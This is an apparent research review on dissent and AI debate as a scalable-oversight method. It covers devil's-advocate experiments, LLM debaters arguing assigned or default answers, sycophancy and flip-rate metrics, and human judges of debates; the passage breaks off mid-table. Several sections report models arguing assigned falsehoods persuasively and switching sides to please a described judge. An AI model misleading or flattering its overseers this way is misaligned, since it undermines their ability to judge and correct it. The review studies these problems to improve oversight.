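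Both experiments also ended with the session, so neither tested for delayed change. Chen and colleagues gave out their questionnaire after the last round, and Sasaki and Inaba asked about eating habits right after the conversation. The description game would be easy to extend. A week later, the researchers could ask each person to describe the same tangram alone, with no payment for matching anyone, and then one the group had never discussed. Someone who had only gone along with the agents should go back to calling the first tangram a rabbit. If someone described both figures as triangles and squares, the agents would have changed how that person looks at tangrams.

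## Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

Most of the AI agents in the last two sections held or dropped their positions because they were instructed to. A debater with an assigned answer is in the same situation, so it resembles a devil's advocate more than a convinced dissenter. The Catholic Church used devil's advocates from 1587 to 1983 to find fault with candidates for sainthood. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard instead from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud. Experiments by Charlan Nemeth suggest that people react differently to these two kinds of critic, even when both make the same arguments.

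### The same script with and without a role

In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Nemeth describes two experiments. In the first, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw were scripted. Either the other three members all agreed with the participant, or one of them wanted a much higher sum. Some participants thought the dissenter believed what she was arguing, while others thought the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were identical in both cases.

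Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more original thoughts, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more support for the view they already held, even though the role is meant to make people question that view.

People might dismiss someone who probably doesn't believe what she is saying. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this with groups of four that discussed a management problem for eight rounds. A confederate typed the same objections in every condition. In three conditions she was assigned to be a devil's advocate, and participants knew that she agreed with her assigned position, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know her view. In the fourth, she argued for her own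 opinion unprompted.

Participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could, and only the sincere dissenter increased the number and quality of those solutions. The three devil's advocates did not differ from one another on any measure, even though participants knew that one advocate believed her own arguments.

Nemeth's account gives the size of each group but not the number of groups or the size of the effects. A small experiment can easily miss a moderate difference, so the lack of any difference between the three devil's advocates is weaker evidence than the advantage of the sincere dissenter. The two outcomes also measure how widely people thought, not whether they came to agree with the dissenter or made a better decision.

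### Why a role might weaken dissent

In the blue-slide experiment, participants seem to have taken persistence as a sign of conviction. When a dissenter has been assigned the role, listeners can attribute her persistence to the assignment, so they have less reason to wonder whether she has noticed something they missed.

But this doesn't explain why the advocate who believed her own arguments did no better. Nemeth thinks role-playing doesn't show courage, because a devil's advocate has permission to object, while someone who objects on her own initiative risks annoying the group. Nemeth also points out, there and in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is playing a part. If they have no chance of changing the other person's mind, they may try to reassure themselves instead.

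An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the group that the advocate may drop her role if they persuade her. If she then stimulates as much thought as a sincere dissenter, courage probably doesn't explain the difference between sincere and assigned dissent.

Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) also report that real disagreement works better, but they find that role-played dissent does reduce this bias. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to stick with a losing choice when their members disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

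However, these groups differed in more than sincerity. People who really disagree usually have different reasons to offer, while Nemeth's dissenters all used one script. Her experiments are therefore the better test of sincerity's effect, and the others are more useful for deciding how to run a meeting.

### An AI as devil's advocate

An AI could take over the role without risking its standing in the group. The experiment in *Voice for the Voiceless* put 96 people in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior earned a bonus. Each group chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. The instructions gave seniors a reason to prefer the safe option and juniors a reason to prefer a bolder one.

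Every group did one task without AI. In the other task, an agent running on GPT-4o joined in about every eight messages. In half the groups, it raised its own objections to the prevailing view. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI raises its own objections | AI passes on the junior's views |
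| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Influence on the decision | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI raised its own objections. One said that the agent made disagreeing feel less lonely, much as a partner did for Asch's participants. Having the AI pass on juniors' private messages backfired, partly because seniors dismissed them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. The juniors sincerely disagreed, but their dissent reached the seniors through an AI that had been assigned to object.

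Seniors typed about 611 characters each in the private-message condition, compared with 537 without AI. Juniors also produced more text, counting the messages they sent through the agent, but this increase was not reliable. Their share of the conversation did not change reliably either.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in 12 groups. An AI devil's advocate increased satisfaction but did not reliably increase psychological safety. This is almost certainly not a replication of the larger experiment, because the juniors' average safety rating with the AI and its standard deviation are identical to those in the half of that experiment where the AI raised its own objections.

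The 12 juniors in the smaller paper had an average safety rating of 3.67 without AI. If they are the same people as 12 of the juniors in the table, the other 12 must have averaged about 4.83 to give the overall figure of 4.25. In that case, passing on private messages lowered safety by about 1.7 points, not the 1.1 shown in the table, and the AI's own objections came with a small rise instead of a small fall.

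The researchers measured how people felt and how much they wrote. They could not measure accuracy because the tasks had no right answer, and they did not check later whether anyone's view had changed. Groups chose the seniors' preferred option in 39 of 48 decisions, but this total combines the tasks with and without AI, so we can't tell from it whether the agent affected any of them. Juniors may have been more satisfied without having more influence.

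The experiment also had no human devil's advocate for comparison, and no AI that participants thought had reached its own conclusion. It therefore can't show whether people discount an AI's dissent because it comes from a machine or because it is part of a role. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, which describes the system's design, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) warn that promoting minority opinions without validating them may introduce new biases.

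### Debaters that argue against their usual answer

An assigned role might also affect the arguments themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared debaters defending the answer they normally gave with debaters defending the opposite one. The questions had no settled answer and were mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

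Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered 300 of these questions five times each. The researchers counted a model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, leaving 145.

Each pair of models debated each question twice, so that both models argued both sides. They wrote their three turns simultaneously, without seeing the other's argument from the same round. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, picked the winner. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

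p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings. The best debater, o3, had a rating of about 111, and Gemini had −88. The formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and o3 won 80% of their debates. To test the effect of prior beliefs, the researchers treated each model as two players, one that argued for its usual answer and one that argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their usual answer.

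Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have tended to pick the same answers as the debaters. Many of the dilemmas have an answer that most people would accept, such as not lying about one's professional certifications. On average, 84.5% of the judge's verdicts on a question went to the same side, whichever models were arguing. Suppose the debaters all usually give the same answer, and the judge picks it 85% of the time regardless of the arguments. Debaters would then win 85% of the time when defending their usual answer and 15% when opposing it, even if they argued equally well on both sides.

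A better test would use questions on which two debaters normally disagree and have both defend the same answer before the same judge. Any difference would then have to come from the debaters, although one might still be more skilled.

The study's second comparison also gives a reason to doubt that models argue worse against their usual answer. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a single model had written for and against its usual answer, and tended to rate those against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and may produce more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation is that an unpopular answer needs more defence, whoever is giving it. Either way, judges shouldn't assume that the better-written case is the one for the model's usual answer.

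### The advantage of speaking second

The same study ran sequential debates, in which the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument and has the last word. Each pair of models had 290 such debates. If the order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145 of them, and more than about 162 wins would be unlikely by chance. The second speaker won far more than expected in five of the six pairings.

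However, speaking order was not independent of the choice of side. The opening model chose which answer to defend after reading a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its usual answer. It often switched to the side such a judge would prefer, which left its usual answer to the second speaker. But the actual judge was not given this outlook and was told to be objective. The second speaker may therefore often have won because it had the side the judge already preferred.

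*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates with assigned answers, so the size of the second speaker's advantage is uncertain. Simultaneous turns avoid this advantage, which is why Carro and colleagues used them in their 2026 experiments.

### What "belief" means here

In the 2025 study, a belief is an answer that a model gives repeatedly and keeps when the question is reworded. All four models met this standard easily, averaging around 0.01 or 0.02 on a measure of inconsistency that runs from 0 to about 1.10. The researchers nevertheless call their method relatively weak. Consistency alone can't show that a model has anything like a person's conviction, because training could make a model repeat an answer just as reliably as conviction would.

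It is safer to call this the model's default answer, the one it gives when nobody has assigned it a side. A default can still affect a debate. For example, a model trained to be honest may be worse at defending claims it would normally reject, whether or not it has any inner conviction.

The default also depends on the model's goal. When choosing a side, the models rarely departed from their usual answer if they knew nothing about the judge, but often did when given a description of a judge who would disagree with it. This looks like sycophancy, though the models were instructed to convince the judge. A debater's choice of side may therefore reflect its guess about the judge more than its default answer.

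Nemeth thinks sincere dissent is effective because others can see the dissenter risking the group's disapproval. An AI debater has no comparable standing in the group to lose, even when it argues for its default answer, so letting it choose its side wouldn't reproduce that risk either.

### Should judges know that positions are assigned?

The best reason to tell judges about the assignment is that they might otherwise mistake a debater's firmness for confidence based on evidence.

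Knowing that a position was assigned can also help a judge detect falsehoods. When Michael and colleagues used AI consultants, judges were right 87% of the time if the consultant was defending the wrong answer but only 74% if it was defending the right one. The researchers suggest that the AI may have lied badly enough to reveal which answer it had been told to defend. Judges would presumably lose this advantage if the AI lied better.

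Nemeth's first experiment provides the main argument against telling judges that both debaters are playing roles. If people respond to a devil's advocate by thinking of more reasons for their own view, a judge who knows this might fall back on what she already believed. That would be a serious drawback, since debate is supposed to correct mistaken judges. But Nemeth's participants were trying to reach a decision with their group, while a judge is there to compare two cases, so the effect on her would probably be smaller.

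None of these AI experiments varied what judges knew about the assignment while keeping the arguments the same. Researchers could show the same transcripts to three groups of judges, telling one that the debaters were assigned their answers, another that they chose them, and the third nothing. They could then compare accuracy and ask judges to list their thoughts, as Nemeth did.

Until someone runs that test, it seems better to tell judges before the debate starts that the debaters' positions are assigned. Hiding this might make judges think harder, but only by misleading them about the debaters, and judges who see many debates would probably figure it out.

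### Should debaters choose their side?

Letting a model choose which answer to defend makes a debate more like its intended use, because the errors that matter most are the ones the model would make on its own. In "On scalable oversight", Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer to 84% of the questions that had no images and no source text hidden from the judge. It defended its chosen answer unopposed in open consultancy and against another copy of itself in open debate.

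Judges in open consultancy tended to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate when the model was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. Suppose judges in open consultancy are correct 90% of the time when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong, while in open debate the figures are 85% and 45%. With a model that is right 84% of the time, overall accuracy is about 79% in both formats, but judges in open debate catch more than twice as many of its errors. This would matter a lot in training, because accepting an error rewards the model for making it.

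The researchers took existing debates with assigned answers and identified the side that matched the model's answer when asked directly, so the model never chose its side during a debate. The results therefore show what happens when a model argues for its default answer, but not whether knowing that the model chose it would affect the judge. In the consultancy sessions of the 2025 study, models also won more often with their default answer, whether they had chosen it or been assigned it.

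If debaters choose which answer to defend, two copies of the same model will often choose the same one, leaving nobody to argue against it. A debater that has information about the judge may also choose whatever the judge wants to hear. Even with assigned answers, Carro and colleagues worried in 2026 that models trained to be truthful might converge on the same position, so they required each debater to keep to one coherent line of argument.

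A reasonable compromise is to ask the model for its answer before it knows anything about the judge or the debate. One debater then defends that answer, and the other has to oppose it. The judge should know how the sides were set, but probably not which debater has the model's default answer. If she knew, she could be right 84% of the time on questions like those above by always siding with that debater, without reading the arguments. If she did this in training, she would also reward every mistake the model made.

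## Language models that keep or drop an answer when challenged

When a debater is free to drop its answer, keeping it when challenged could be evidence that the answer is right. Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is.

### What firmness is worth

Suppose an AI gives an answer, someone challenges it without offering a new reason, and the AI keeps its answer. Write R for "the answer is right", W for "the answer is wrong" and H for "the AI held firm". In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

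P(R | H) / P(W | H) = [P(R) / P(W)] × [P(H | R) / P(H | W)]

When the AI holds firm, the judge multiplies the odds she gave its answer before the challenge by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability that the AI holds firm if it is right, divided by the probability that it holds firm if it is wrong.

In an invented example, a model keeps 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones when challenged. When it keeps an answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A judge who gave the answer a 50% chance of being right should therefore move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A judge who started at 20% should move to about 27%. If the model also kept 90% of its wrong answers, the ratio would be 1 and the judge should not move. A debater ordered never to concede keeps 100% of both, so its ratio is also 1, however long it holds out.

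The same model drops 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If it drops an answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so a judge who gave that answer a 50% chance of being right should lower the estimate to 20%. Dropping an answer is much stronger evidence here than keeping one, because this model keeps most of its answers whether they are right or wrong.

Repeated refusals to change an answer add less evidence than they seem to. If the judge in the koala example treated four refusals as independent evidence, she would multiply her odds by 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 and go from 50% to about 84%. This would be correct only if the model had an independent 40% chance of dropping a wrong answer at every challenge. But whatever made it keep a wrong answer the first time, such as a common error in its training data, is still there the second time. If right answers that survive the first challenge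 survive each later one 98% of the time, and wrong answers 93%, four refusals multiply her odds by 1.5 × (0.98 / 0.93)³ ≈ 1.76, which takes her to about 64%. If every answer that survives the first challenge survives them all, she should stay at the 60% she reached after the first refusal.

Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found that the errors of seven models had an average correlation of 0.285. By the paper's formula, the seven are equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.285) ≈ 2.6 independent models.

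### Attached to first answers, oversensitive to criticism

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied why models keep or change their answers. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it advice from an invented second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the letters "xx" replaced it. Psychologists can't run this comparison on people, because people remember their first answers.

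Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was 21 points higher than a Bayesian observer's would have been. In an easy task about even numbers, Gemma changed its answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers replaced its right answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when they left the right answer in place, so it was not simply copying the answer it saw.

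Disagreement had the opposite effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount, which in this example would take it to about 37%. Gemma gave agreeing advice almost exactly the right weight. Even when opposing advice came from an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is worthless on a question with two options, Gemma changed its answer more than half of the time if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

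The same model can therefore keep its answer or drop it too readily depending on what is in its context. A debater normally sees its own earlier turns, and some of its consistency probably comes from that alone. These rates combine right and wrong answers, so they don't give a likelihood ratio. But Gemma was less likely to change answers it had been confident about, and its confidence was fairly well calibrated, so its firmness was probably some evidence that it was right.

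Confidence seems even less informative in competitive debates. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 three-round policy debates between ten models, which privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their average stated chance still rose from 50% to 57.1%.

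These debaters had assigned sides and were predicting whether they would win, not whether their claims were true, so the study doesn't show that they became more confident in their claims. But if confidence rises on both sides, a judge can't use it to tell which side is right.

A model's internal signals may not show whether an answer it keeps is correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked an internal signal that was supposed to indicate accuracy, but in Qwen2.5-7B the signal rose when the model kept a wrong answer. The result held on new questions for that model and Llama-3-8B but not for three others.

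### Rates for right and wrong answers

The likelihood ratio is the share of right answers a model keeps divided by the share of wrong answers it keeps. Most researchers instead report the share of right answers the model drops and the share of wrong answers it corrects. When a question has more than two options, the model can also swap one wrong answer for another. Subtracting the corrected share from 100% therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of wrong answers kept, and so a lower limit on the ratio.

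In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), when users asked a Claude model for clarification on answerable questions, it kept about 98% of its right answers and 57–59% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.7, close to the invented example. It corrected only 12–24% of its wrong answers, because many of the others became new wrong answers. The correction rate alone would have shown only that the ratio was at least 1.1 to 1.3.

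Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before answering again. Nee and colleagues compiled results for ten models from tests in which the user suggested a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and the correct answer if it was wrong. The table gives ratios calculated from both papers.

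| Model and condition | Source | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept, at most | Likelihood ratio, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, up to 96 tokens | Lee | 91.6% | 87.7% | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, up to 1,024 tokens | Lee | 86.4% | 56.8% | 1.5 |
| OLMo-2 7B, no reasoning | Lee | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Nee and colleagues | 96.1% | 68.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | Nee and colleagues | 91.7% | 20.1% | 4.6 |
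| Claude Sonnet 4 | Nee and colleagues | 80.6% | 17.8% | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Nee and colleagues | 52.4% | 0.2% | over 200 |
| Gemma3-4B | Nee and colleagues | 50.1% | 64.2% | 0.78 |

GPT-4o-mini gave up fewer right answers than any other model in that comparison, but it also resisted most correct suggestions, so its keeping an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave up nearly half of its right answers but accepted almost every correct suggestion, so the answers it kept were nearly always right. Its ratio is very large but rests on roughly one wrong answer that it kept, so the exact figure means little. Still, when a model that gives way easily keeps its answer, that can be strong evidence that the answer is right.

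This works only if the challenger has the right answer whenever the model is wrong. In a debate between two answers, one of which is right, the opponent meets this condition. But a confused user may reply to a wrong answer with a different wrong answer, and the high ratios would not apply in that case.

The amount of room Qwen3-4B had to reason strongly affected how it responded to a challenge. With a limit of 96 tokens, or around 70 words, it kept more of its right answers than with 1,024, but it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong ones. With the longer limit it corrected 43.2%, and the challenge raised its overall accuracy by 5.7 points.

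### Checking again or just giving in

The models in the table are small or fairly old. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six of these also answered arithmetic questions with only two possible answers, so dropping a wrong answer meant giving the right one.

In one test, Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked solutions presented as its own earlier answers. Some were correct, and others contained an error that led to a wrong answer. When a user tentatively questioned the answer, Sonnet kept 94% of the correct solutions and 43% of the wrong ones, so it kept correct solutions about 2.2 times as often. When the user expressed doubt differently, it kept 96% and 62%, or about 1.5 times as often. These figures come from around 20 problems.

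Sonnet seems to have taken the challenge as a request to check its work. In the main arithmetic experiment, it showed calculations in 15% of its replies when nobody objected and in 70–91% under four of the six polite challenges. Most of those replies ended on the right answer. By contrast, when a user stated the opposite view, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and it dropped right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A judge therefore has no reason to think an answer is right because Haiku kept it under that kind of challenge.

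A fresh calculation is therefore a better sign of a correct answer than firmness alone. A calculation from before the challenge is less helpful because it can lead the model to keep a wrong answer. When a user expressed doubt, Sonnet was 29 to 41 percentage points less likely to correct a wrong answer if it had come with a flawed derivation than if it had come with no working.

Recent models also differ widely in how often they keep their answers to questions about images. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, challenged ten models with unsupported claims and subtracted the changes that occurred without a challenge. The models lost between 6.2 and 72.8 percentage points of their right answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost the least, but it also corrected the fewest wrong answers, at 15.4 points. Grok 4.6 lost about as few right answers and corrected considerably more wrong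 ones.

Jawaid and colleagues also ran something like Asch's experiment on the models. Every model dropped more right answers when three invented peers all gave the same answer than when it saw other models' real answers, which were often divided. Seeing the real answers helped all ten models correct mistakes, and five of them lost no measurable number of right answers.

### Why a flip rate can't measure sycophancy or stubbornness

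Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user rather than answer accurately. Stubbornness is the opposite failure, keeping an answer despite good evidence against it. Many studies report a single flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a challenge.

A model's flip rate, or how often it changes its answers, doesn't show whether the changes make it more accurate. If two models each get 70 of 100 questions right and then change 20 answers, one could end at 50% by dropping 20 right answers and the other at 90% by correcting 20 wrong ones. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), panels of three copies of the same model discussed each question. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but the Llama panels lost a correct majority 8.5% of the time and the Sonnet panels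 2.2%.

*Who Flips?* (2026) measures flips only among right answers. This is only a partial test, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), a student insists that correct engineering homework is wrong. Thirteen models rejected between 1.6% and 50% of correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves. The student also says that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all disagree with the solution. An answer key is normally good evidence, so a model that isn't sure of its own calculation has some reason to give way, and not all of these rejections are sycophancy.

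Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the user. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that when models merely reflected on their answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of them and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. A researcher who doesn't measure how often a model changes its answers on reflection alone could mistake an unstable model for a deferential one.

How far a model shifts also depends on how the user challenges it. Huang and Zhang found that on moral questions, GPT-5-mini moved 38 points when a user stated the opposite view and 5 points when the user only expressed doubt. Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22 points respectively. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, so a ranking of models by sycophancy depends on which kind the test uses.

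The change in overall accuracy is no substitute. Lee expresses it as

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

where a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it drops. A challenge helps only if a is below c / (c + k). On one set of science questions, OLMo-2 7B corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers and dropped 12.8% of its right ones. It started at 76.6% accuracy, just above the break-even point of 74.2%, so it lost about 1.2 points, although a loss that small could be due to chance. As *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also notes, an accurate model has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix.

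A judge could learn something from seeing whether OLMo kept its answer when challenged, even though its final answers were no better on average. OLMo kept 87.2% of its right answers and at most 63.2% of its wrong ones, so it was at least about 1.4 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one.

What counts as stubbornness also depends on the evidence in the test. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly, supplies a deliberately false passage that supports a different answer, and counts the model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer. This measures whether a model uses the documents it receives, but it also penalises the model for keeping a correct answer.

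### Training models to update

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do both. Training only to resist, the obvious way to reduce sycophancy, produced models that kept more right answers but were nearly impossible to correct. Models trained only to accept persuasion were easier to correct but gave up more right answers. Training on a balanced mixture gave the best overall accuracy. It also helped when a strong model worked with a weaker one, because these pairs did well whichever model spoke first, while the accuracy of pairs with other training depended on the order.

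Later work suggests that balance is harder to achieve. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested models' responses to pressure and evidence separately. In the pressure test, a user proposed a wrong answer without a reason. In the evidence test, a model that had answered wrongly received a note supporting the right answer. They trained four open models on pairs of better and worse replies, using examples of resisting pressure, examples of accepting evidence, or both.

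On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure lowered the share of right answers it abandoned by 32.9 percentage points. It also lowered the share of wrong answers the model corrected when given evidence by 53.7 points. On mathematics problems, training it to accept evidence raised corrections by 15 points, but the share of right answers it abandoned under pressure rose by 11.7 points. Joint training, which targets both skills, worked well in some cases. On questions about obscure people and things, it lowered the share of right answers the same model abandoned by 46.9 points and raised corrections by 13.5 points. But joint training failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well, gave way more often on all four datasets after being trained to resist.

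Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models defer to users more because they give a user's opinion too much weight as evidence than because they try to please the user. In their experiments, models deferred to a user's mistake about as much when only an independent grader would see the answer. They were also more likely to follow a source if the prompt described it as more accurate.

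The same tendency to adopt suggestions seems to produce both good and bad updates. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources only slightly more often than suggestions from users.

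Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in two open models. Out of billions of weights, they set 1,000 that supported sycophantic answers to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Lee got a similar result by adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it answered without reasoning. The adjustment cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

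More reasoning can ease this trade-off. On the science questions, giving Qwen3-4B more room to reason raised its correction rate from 21.3% to 49.6%, while it still dropped 3.6% of its right answers. Training a model to recheck its work may therefore do better than rewarding it for keeping its answer, but none of these studies tested that directly.

Trainers also have to decide what counts as a good change of answer. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change should be judged by the evidence the model had at the time, because reliable sources are sometimes wrong and a baseless guess can turn out to be correct. This makes sense for training because a model can't learn to follow information it didn't have. A judge still needs to know how often the model is right when it holds firm, so developers would have to measure that as well as whether its changes fit the evidence.

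Training debaters never to back down would make answers less accurate even if no judge were fooled. Li and colleagues replayed 6,925 debates among copies of a model and worked out what would have happened if every panel had kept its first majority answer. Doing so would have prevented 251 changes from right to wrong, but also 804 from wrong to right.

If training on judges' verdicts produces such debaters anyway, the likelihood ratio in the invented example falls from 1.5 to 1. A judge who still moves from 50% to 60% when the model holds firm is then using the outdated ratio.

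## AI debate and single-adviser sessions before human judges

A debater ordered never to concede will be equally firm whether it is right or wrong, so a judge should ignore its firmness. Whether people can ignore it may depend on whether someone equally firm is arguing the other side. Two studies of human judges who already had an opinion compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed.

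### Ten topics most people know little about

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments for their 2026 study. They used Claude Opus 4.5 for every debater and consultant, and instructed it not to concede or abandon its assigned statement. The topics were scientific and technical developments such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules.

Each participant first chose between a true and a false general belief about one topic, such as whether people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false belief. Participants then chose between two statements on a narrower question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the aircraft example, the narrower question was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false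 one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. After the debate or consultancy, participants answered the narrower question again.

The two debaters each wrote three turns of up to 100 words, with both sides writing at the same time. Each debater also had to argue from the general belief that matched its statement. This committed the dishonest debater to a whole false picture of the world, which gave the honest one more to attack than a single false answer would have. In the debate about American policy, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

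Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate. It fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among the 80 who talked to a consultant, which was wrong half the time by design. The consultant still changed many minds, moving 16 people (20%) from wrong to right and 18 (22.5%) from right to wrong. After a debate, 19 people (20.7%) went from wrong to right and only four (4.3%) went from right to wrong.

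Judges' confidence rose more after consultancy, which did not improve their accuracy, than after debate. It rose by 16 points after consultancy, from 57 to 73, and by 10 points after debate, from 58 to 68.

The size of the debate effect is uncertain. The debate group started well below 50%, so some of its gain may have been a return to the average, and its final score of 53 right answers out of 92 is not reliably better than chance. Another 232 people in the same study read a debate before discussing it with others. When they are included, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. That gain is very unlikely to be chance, and 10 points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the debate group's 16.

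The scoring also depends on what counts as true. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. Anyone who doubted that 3D printing has produced human organs counted as holding a false general belief, although whether it has depends on what one calls an organ.

The two formats differed in interactivity as well as in the number of advocates. People in consultancy typed questions to the consultant, whereas people in the debate condition only read a transcript. Asking questions may make people more involved, or they may ask about the wrong things, and either could affect their verdicts.

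### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) let judges ask questions in both debates and single-adviser sessions, called consultancies. From 650 candidates, they picked 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in three rounds and could cite reference sources. The study covers 448 debates and 448 consultancies, but each person judged several, so they provide less evidence than 896 independent observations would.

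Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The table compares how often judges changed their minds in the two studies. Some counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Study and format | Right judges who became wrong | Wrong judges who became right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science topics, debate | 11% (4 of 38) | 35% (19 of 54) |
| Science topics, consultancy | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |
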